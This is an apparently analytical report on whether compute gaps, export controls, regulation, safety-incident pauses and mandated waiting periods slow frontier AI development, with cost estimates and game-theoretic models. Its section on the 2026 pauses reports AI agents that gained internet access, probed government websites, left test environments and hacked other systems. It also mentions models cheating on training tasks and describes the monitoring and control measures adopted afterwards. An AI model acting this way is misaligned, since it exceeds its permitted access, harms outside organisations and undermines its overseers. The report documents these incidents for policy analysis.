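If cheap models eventually do everything customers want, a lead bought with a huge training run will not pay for long. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer that keeps increasing its spending with a "meek" developer whose training budget stays fixed. Better chips and algorithms help both. Effective compute grows by a factor $a$ each year for the meek developer and by a larger factor $b$ for the frontier developer. The meek developer catches up on a performance measure $P$ if

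$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0$$

where $C_0$ is the compute they both start with. This is true of any measure with a ceiling, such as a test score, because both developers approach the same maximum. For well-behaved measures without a ceiling, it is true only if performance grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, which is extremely slow. The time horizon grows much faster than that, roughly as a power of compute, so on that measure the gap never closes.

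The gap between the same two models can therefore narrow by one measure while it widens by another. In the table, both models start with a time horizon of one hour, which doubles every seven months for the frontier model and every fourteen months for the small-budget model. As a simplification of METR's curve, the odds of success on a one-hour task equal the model's time horizon in hours.

| Months | Frontier horizon | Small-budget horizon | Frontier success on a one-hour task | Small-budget success on a one-hour task |
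|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 28 | 16 hours | 4 hours | 94% | 80% |
| 56 | 256 hours | 16 hours | 99.6% | 94% |

Customers who only need one-hour tasks done will soon have little reason to pay for the frontier model, but those who want to hand over a month's work will have more reason every year. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the commercial case for ever larger training runs depends on which of these abilities companies can charge for. If revenue stops growing fast enough with scale, frontier developers will slow their spending and the gap in compute may shrink. Fogelson and colleagues also note that some markets reward whoever is best, even by a small margin, such as when a single bidder wins a contract.

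The result applies to the long run, but the gap can widen for years before it closes, as it does between months 14 and 28 in the table. The result also assumes both developers get the same algorithms. Leading laboratories keep many of their algorithms secret, which slows the followers, but papers like DeepSeek's speed them up.

### Why developers open or close their weights

Open-weight releases influence the race between AI companies, but they also partly result from it. OpenAI published its early models but kept GPT-3 closed, citing the danger of misuse, although critics noted that the secrecy began when models became commercially useful. After R1, Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness. In August 2025, the company released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. The open model scored about 9 points below GPT-5 on the Epoch index, so OpenAI gave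 away little that its best customers were paying for. Meta moved in the opposite direction. It had led open-weight development with Llama, but Epoch AI lists its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available through an API and not as open-weight.

Moonshot had a practical reason to publish K3's weights. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after K3's launch because it had run out of computing capacity. American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, but companies elsewhere can run K3 on their own chips once they have the weights. However, in the model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, resources that anyone can reuse attract customers now but can make it easier for them to switch to a competitor later. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025),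 developers also take regulation into account when choosing how open to be.

The effect of open-weight releases on the frontier is hard to estimate because a close race could cause both more releases and faster progress. Developers that are behind have more reason to publish their weights than developers that are ahead, and they may publish more when the race is close.

### The missing evidence

Nobody has measured the net effect of open-weight releases on frontier progress. Judging by R1 and K3, such releases are unlikely to cause a large, immediate cut in spending. But investment was already rising fast for other reasons when both models were released, and it might have risen faster or more slowly without them.

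The closest thing to a systematic test comes from financial markets. Björkegren studied 23 open and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025. Long-term interest rates on US government bonds tended to rise by about 0.1 percentage points around open releases and fall by about as much around closed ones. Shares in American AI companies may have done worse around open releases, but the data were too noisy to tell. The method relies on release dates being unrelated to other market news, and it measures investors' beliefs rather than research progress.

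A direct test would need records of how laboratories changed their training budgets, research staff and release dates after a rival published its weights. It would also need releases whose timing did not depend on competition between laboratories, such as a leak or a release prompted by a sudden change in one country's law. The leak of Meta's first Llama model in March 2023 nearly met this second requirement, but Meta had already announced the model and was giving approved researchers access. Laboratories also have not published budgets detailed enough to show whether they reacted.

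## Have laws and export controls changed the pace so far?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls have affected an input to frontier AI more directly than any other rule. They also allow a comparison between Chinese laboratories and American ones, which could still buy the chips. Laws on AI developers are newer and require much less.

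### Four years of chip controls

The first rule banned chips that both computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed fast but had slower links. DeepSeek used the H800 for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). A second rule banned the H800 in October 2023. In December 2024 the US government restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

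Policy then changed direction more than once. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and for some models' weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

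The controls also applied only to sales, so a Chinese company could still rent time on an advanced chip in Malaysia. A new rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, the H100, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule cannot yet have affected any model.

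Enforcement has been a weak point. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China.

### How much compute can China get?

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then uses Huawei's chip sales to estimate what the buildings contain. It puts the site's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of that of the largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

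China has plenty of data centres but too few chips to fill them. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity there, compared with 56 in the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 to Nvidia's 6 million, and that its flagship chip has a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300. In total, Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Export controls are a direct cause of the shortage, because they keep the most advanced chip-making machines from Huawei's manufacturer. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

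The table converts these and other estimates into H100s.

| Source of computing power | Millions of H100s |
|---|---|
| Horinger | 0.08 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | about 0.75 |
| Foreign cloud capacity available to China in 2026 | about 1 |
| Foreign cloud capacity available to China by the end of 2027 (forecast) | 2.8 |
| Three million H200s | about 3 |
| Nvidia's production in 2026 | about 19 |

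The cloud figures come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report. If they are right, foreign clouds gave China access to more computing power than a year of Huawei's production. But *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out in May 2026 that cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. The forecast for 2027 was also made before the November rule.

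Smuggling is harder to measure. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million, which suggests that buyers had few alternatives. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

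### The capability gap

Every model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months. China did not match American models in 2025, although RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that spring that it probably would. Four leading Chinese models released between July and December all scored about 145 on the index, while the best American score reached 150 in August and 154 in November.

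The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found a similar gap. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked only two months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of those tests are private.

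Other measures give a less consistent picture:

- Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%.
- Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- On cyberattack tests in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and leading American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

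A small percentage gap in scores can still mean a lag of many months, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. It is also unclear whether the lag has grown or shrunk since the summer. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind on one general index in December, but Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months.

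### Does the gap measure the effect of the controls?

The gap would measure the effect of the controls only if Chinese laboratories would otherwise have been level with American ones. We can't check this against earlier years, because Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first rule. Laboratories in countries not subject to the controls also trail American ones. The French company Mistral could buy Nvidia's best chips, yet its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on the index, below the 139 that DeepSeek's R1, released that January, scored. Mistral's margin of error is wide, but access to chips was clearly not enough to reach the frontier. American companies also had far more money. The Stanford report puts their private AI investment at $285.9 billion.

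The controls would also need to have worked for most of the period. DeepSeek bought H800s legally, so R1's success mainly shows that the first rule still allowed sales of powerful chips. Chips remain useful for years, and Chinese companies stockpiled them, so later rules reduce the supply only gradually.

The gap could also understate the controls' effect, because Chinese laboratories can copy American ones. They read American papers and can train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. CAISI finds that the American lead has tended to stay at roughly eight months. If the controls had caused a lasting slowdown in China, the lead should have grown every year. A steady lead looks more like a one-off delay, or a lag that existed before the controls, but a laboratory that copies well could also stay eight months behind even if its own research slowed down.

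Chinese laboratories appear to have made up for some of their disadvantage in compute in other ways. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about a sixteenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The slope of 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues found implies that Kimi should score about 18 index points lower, but it scored only 5 lower. Kimi came out three months after GPT-5, which at the frontier's recent pace accounts for 3 or 4 of the 13 points between the expected and actual gaps. The other 9 or 10 could come from more efficient methods, distillation or tuning to the tests, or from errors in the compute estimates, since the one for GPT-5 is speculative.

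Scarcity probably encouraged some of the efficiency, as the theory of directed technical change predicts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further, arguing that controls strengthened Chinese companies. It cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which the affected ones spent more on research and filed more patents. But research spending and patents measure effort rather than results. Huawei's 2026 flagship chip still has half the computing speed of an H100 from 2022, and *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company cannot yet meet demand in China.

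The most direct evidence of harm comes from a single laboratory, DeepSeek, whose use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model after R1, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and that developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and beginning to train them, so the disadvantage of using them may be shrinking.

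### One follower or the whole frontier?

Export controls have not visibly slowed the global frontier of AI. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the leading score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The labs with the leading scores could buy as many advanced chips as they could afford.

The controls may even have helped American laboratories. Three million H200s would be about a sixth of Nvidia's 2026 production by computing power, and some of the factory capacity and memory needed to make them would otherwise go into chips for American customers. Chinese efficiency methods also spread abroad through published papers. But stronger Chinese rivals might have pushed American laboratories to move faster, and nobody has estimated the net effect. The controls probably set Chinese laboratories back by some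 months, but there is no good estimate of how many.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that export controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot prevent a lab from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained.

### What laws ask of developers

Europe, California and New York regulate frontier developers mainly through documents, tests and reports.

| Law | Applies from | What it requires for the largest models | Largest fine |
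|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, document and test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
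| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

None of these laws requires permission to train a model. The EU's extra duties begin at $10^{25}$ operations of training compute, and the American laws begin at $10^{26}$. The EU Act also exempts most research and testing before a model goes on sale, although a developer may have to notify the Commission during training. China's rules similarly leave out research and internal use, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, but impose security assessments and other duties on public-facing services.

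Compliance costs are small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. An H100 performs roughly $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second in training, so at $2 an hour a run of $10^{26}$ operations costs about $140 million. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is five times that size, or about $700 million. If a laboratory employed 50 people on compliance at $400,000 each, it would spend $20 million a year. That is 3% of the cost of the Grok 4 run and 0.05% of Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

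Even the largest fines are small compared with what leading laboratories spend on research. The EU's maximum fine for OpenAI, based on its 2025 revenue, would have been about $390 million, or 2% of the company's research budget. The Commission's power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market is a more serious threat, because it puts all of a laboratory's European sales at risk. The Commission has had that power for only four months. In early December, after incidents with AI agents, it was still preparing its first formal investigations.

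There is no public sign that any of these laws has made a leading laboratory cancel, shrink or postpone a training run. If laboratories were avoiding the laws, their models might cluster just below the compute thresholds, as French companies clustered at 49 employees to avoid rules that applied at 50. Epoch AI's estimates for several open-weight models, mostly Chinese, fall between $3.4$ and $4.9\times10^{24}$ operations, about half the European threshold or less. That seems too low to be avoidance, and a shortage of chips is a simpler explanation. Leading American laboratories have trained models above the threshold. GPT-4 had already used about twice the threshold amount by 2023, before the law existed.

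This is partly because the laws mostly require what the leading laboratories were already doing. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such measures were still voluntary. More demanding proposals also failed to become law. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that ban from the final law. Lenient rules have therefore had little effect, but we can't infer from this that stricter ones would also have little effect.

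### Late releases in Europe

Companies have often released AI products later in the European Union than in the United States.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Delay | Main public reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Privacy regulator's questions |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None given in detail |
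| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Privacy regulator's objections to training data |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | None given in detail |

All of these releases came before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied. Where the companies gave a reason, they cited privacy or competition law. Meta went further in September 2024 by excluding companies based in the EU from its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images.

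The delays affected customers but not training, since the models already existed. Lost revenue could slow later models, but probably not by much. A laboratory that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe would lose 5% of a year's revenue if it lost three months of European sales. If compute has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to revenue, as in the earlier illustration, compute would fall by 2.5%, which would lower the index by about 0.16 points. At 14 points a year, that is a delay of about four days.

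### The licence letter to Anthropic

In 2026 the US government interrupted a frontier release more abruptly, telling Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not screen users by nationality at short notice, particularly foreigners working legally in the United States. Anthropic therefore switched the models off for everyone. On 1 July it restored international access to the more widely used model with tighter safeguards.

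The letter affected the release of Fable 5 but had no visible effect on training. Anthropic had been selling the model in June, so customers lost access to it for less than a month. The company's revenue and compute spending both kept rising fast in the following quarter.

The episode still shows how quickly a government can act without a new law. The letter used general export-control powers, which remained in force after the AI Diffusion Rule ended. Similar powers could affect research if officials applied them to a laboratory's own foreign staff. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites research that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China. Some are now American citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not treat as foreign, but a strict rule could keep many researchers away from the models they work on.

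### Governments also push the other way

The US government has done at least as much to speed AI up as to slow it down. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, wider access to compute and exports of complete AI systems to allies. On the day it released the plan, the government also ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, although many of the important decisions are local.

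Tax policy probably affects more of the spending. A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the whole price of new equipment at once instead of over several years. For a chip, which would ordinarily be deducted over five years, this saves about 3% of the price at a 21% tax rate and a 10% cost of capital. In Wachter and Wachter's investment equation, with a capital share of one-third, a 3% lower price makes a company want about 5% more capital. The world's stock of AI chips grows by that much in two weeks. The tax break therefore raises the level of investment a little but would not keep it growing faster.

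Public procurement has been smaller still. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it signed contracts of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Even if the department had paid OpenAI the full amount within a year, the contract would have added only 1.5% to the company's 2025 revenue.

China's support focuses more on chips. In 2024 it set up a semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to invest over many years. The five largest American cloud companies expected to spend sixteen times as much in 2026 alone. But subsidies may matter more in China, because its companies cannot freely buy the best foreign equipment.

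Fear of falling behind may have a larger effect than any of this money, because it influences which rules governments adopt. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes China's advances as increasing the pressure on American companies and policymakers. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that the country was in a race with its adversaries. A month earlier the European Commission had proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, partly to help European companies compete. A close race makes governments less willing to slow their own laboratories, but it also gives Washington a reason to tighten chip controls on China.

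### Would development simply move elsewhere?

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that rules in one country only move development to another. Companies can serve a model to customers anywhere through the internet, researchers can change countries, and a rival government may welcome a laboratory whose leaders feel unwelcome at home. Chinese companies have already moved some of their computing abroad by renting chips in Southeast Asia that they could not import.

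A rule is least likely to slow frontier AI when it applies in a place with few of the inputs. Restricting training on EU territory, for example, would hardly slow frontier progress, because the leading laboratories train most of their models elsewhere. But the AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, so a developer can escape the Act only by giving up European customers.

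A US federal limit on training would be much harder to avoid. The United States has about half of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have a quarter as much as the United States, and existing customers use much of it. A laboratory that moved would also need chips, and the November rule shows that the US government can attach conditions to American chips in any country. Money and staff move more easily than data centres, but most of the investors and cloud companies that fund frontier AI are American, so a federal rule could reach them too.

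Development could still continue at laboratories already abroad. Suppose that all American laboratories stopped tomorrow and Chinese ones were eight months behind. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, the Chinese laboratories would reach today's American level in eight months, and the world frontier would then start to rise again. If their progress fell to half that pace without a leader to copy, they would need sixteen months. They also have far less compute, so they might keep progressing more slowly after that, which would make the slowdown last. The relocation argument is therefore a good reason to expect that a rule in one country would not stop AI progress for long, but a strict American rule could still slow it.

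## Do safety incidents slow the frontier laboratories?

No law has yet made a leading laboratory stop training a model, but OpenAI voluntarily paused training twice in 2026, both times after incidents involving its own AI systems. These pauses are the closest thing so far to a test of whether incidents slow frontier AI development.

### The pauses of 2026

By July, OpenAI had trained a model to work on hard problems for long periods and had given some staff access to it. The model failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew access and used the failures to design new tests.

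A larger interruption followed in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold without giving a restart date, and many other Astra jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

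In late September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* dates the decision to 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites. It also reports that OpenAI expected to pause again as other issues emerged. Beaumont's (2026) *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* reports that on 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* reports that training resumed on 1 October and that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations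 of unauthorised activity by its agents.

Regulators have moved more slowly. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can do little about how either company tests unreleased models.

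### What did the pauses cost?

Suppose that all progress at a laboratory stops for $d$ days and then resumes at the old rate. If the time horizon doubles every $D$ days, the laboratory ends up below its old path by

$$1 - 2^{-d/D}$$

The table applies this formula to OpenAI's pauses and to a delay that Anthropic announced in November, using both the old doubling time of seven months and the more recent one of about 110 days.

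| Interruption | Days | Loss at a 7-month doubling time | Loss at a 110-day doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: some reinforcement learning | 14 | 4.5% | 8.4% |
| OpenAI, September: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 6 (from 25 September) to 11 (from 20 September) | 1.9–3.5% | 3.7–6.7% |
| Both OpenAI pauses | 20 to 25 | 6.3–7.8% | 12–15% |
| Anthropic, from November: first stage of training its next model | at least 42 | 13% | 23% |

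A lost day means more lost progress when progress is faster. Even so, every loss in the table would be too small to detect, given METR's factor-of-two error for a single model.

The true losses are probably smaller, because new chips keep arriving during a pause and researchers keep developing ideas. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls the resulting stock of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this setback.

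OpenAI's September pause covered more of the company's work, so it probably delayed research by a larger share of the pause's length. The August figure may be too low, because it counts only the two weeks and not the runs that stayed on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Customers barely noticed the August pause. Two weeks after announcing it, OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, which explained the stronger safeguards for releasing Astra, and the model was on sale within days. Rivals kept working during the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. The frontier as a whole therefore slowed less than OpenAI did. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no slowdown, but GPT-6 Astra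 was on sale before the September pause, so the estimate is weak evidence about that pause's effect.

### Rules that remain after the pause

Like the accident at Three Mile Island, OpenAI's pauses left lasting rules behind:

- Frontier training now runs without internet access, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports.
- OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.
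- OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release.
- Four outside groups, including METR, now assess the company's safeguards from inside, under the arrangement in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

The slowdown from monitoring is the easiest to estimate. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. If the company monitored all of its research compute this way, the same budget would cover 17% less research. With research compute growing fourfold a year, that would put it about seven weeks behind where it would be without monitoring. The actual delay is shorter because monitoring covers only part of the research, but it could still exceed the length of the September pause.

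Frequent alarms could also cause delays. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. If one alarm a day stopped a run for an hour, the run would lose about 15 days over a year. OpenAI hasn't published how often alarms stop work.

A fixed overhead like this causes only a one-off delay. The rules would cause a lasting slowdown if the overhead kept rising, for example because each new model needed a longer review than the last. OpenAI expects AI to take over most security work, which might keep the overhead down. Some of the safety work could even help progress, since a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks is less useful.

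### Calls to slow down

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

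Anthropic had moved the other way in February, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety criticised the company for this. A laboratory that pauses alone gives up revenue and part of its lead, so a promise to pause becomes harder to keep as the race gets closer. But a laboratory that keeps up also adds to the pressure on the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field" but argues that a leader can also spread better safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to lead causes other companies to race too, and that Anthropic could spread good practices from second place.

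Amodei published the second essay on 30 November. He still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he proposes a law that would make companies assess risks, submit to outside testing and give evaluators access similar to what employees have. The law would also let the government block dangerous training. The proposal most relevant to the pace of AI would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models.

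Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. The delay is therefore evidence that concern about risk can slow a laboratory, but not that incidents do.

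David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He meant that leading companies would write rules that protect them from competition. The objection is partly right about testing and paperwork, which are small costs for Anthropic and large ones for a new company. It is weaker against a compulsory wait, which would apply directly to whoever has just built a much better model. But a wait could protect the leaders from one another by making it harder for any of them to pull far ahead.

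Companies that slow down together without a law requiring it also risk antitrust suits. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Even if the suit fails, it gives lawyers a reason to advise against any joint pause. A delay required by law would avoid this risk because companies would not need to agree to it with their rivals.

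### A wait in every generation

A single halt shifts the capability curve once. A wait in every generation of models can reduce its slope. If each generation takes $n$ days and lengthens the time horizon by the same factor, and if all work on the next generation stops for a wait of $w$ days, the doubling time becomes

$$D' = D\left(1 + \frac{w}{n}\right)$$

The table assumes a generation of 180 days and the current doubling time of 110 days.

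| Rule | New doubling time | Behind the old trend after one year | Behind after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week halt | 110 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| 14-day wait each generation | 119 days | 26 days | 53 days |
| 60-day wait each generation | 147 days | 91 days | 183 days |
| 90-day wait each generation | 165 days | 122 days | 243 days |

After one year, the six-week halt has delayed progress more than the repeated 14-day wait, but after two years the repeated wait has caused the longer delay, which keeps growing.

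Amodei's rule would be milder than this, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Its effect depends on how much AI contributes to research. If the feedback loop inside a laboratory has a strength of 0.59, the central estimate, and a rule makes research rely on models 60 days older, the laboratory eventually falls 35 days behind. Its new models are then also 35 days late, which adds another 21 days, and so on until the total delay levels off at about 86 days. With a loop this weak, even a permanent rule causes only a one-off delay. If the loop reaches 1, each round adds as much delay as the one before, and the slowdown lasts for as long as the loop stays that strong.

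Forecasting models with stronger feedback loops give longer delays. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate until it produces superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Lifland similarly expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He assumes, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

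Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself. Even if every wait counted in full, they would add only 84 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might add. Under Amodei's proposal, however, a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

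### Could rival countries agree to stop?

A wait in one country also gives foreign laboratories time to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research, at speed $a$, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share $\delta$ of the capability gap $G$ each month. In the simplest version of the model, if the leader stops, the follower catches up after

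$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. There is less to learn as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. In Gan's main example, learning from the leader provides 81% of the follower's initial progress, and catching up takes 12 months. The leader can therefore stop alone for about a year, but not for longer without losing its lead.

Gan then asks when both countries would agree to stop and keep the agreement. Each would most like to advance secretly while the other waits, but both prefer a joint pause to a race. He gives a successful secret advance a value of $B = 3.2$, a joint pause $C = 2.5$ and a race $R = 1$. Inspectors discover cheating at a rate of $m$ findings a month, and the other country then has to respond within a window of $w$ months. The agreement can hold if

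$$\frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{B-R}{C-R} \;\le\; m \;\le\; \frac{C-R}{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the cost of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that makes cheating unattractive, and the right side is the most that each country will pay for. With $\eta = 27$, the window must be at least 6.9 months.

Gan's main result is that an agreement to pause can fail even when neither country breaks it. Gan assumes that both countries double their compute every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later makes faster progress. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. It drops below the required 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth.

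Halving the cost of monitoring extends that date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Verified safety research by both countries extends the date to month 25.5. More equal rivals have less time. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could start at the original cost of monitoring. Compute growth shortens the window, so a cap on that growth would make the window shrink more slowly.

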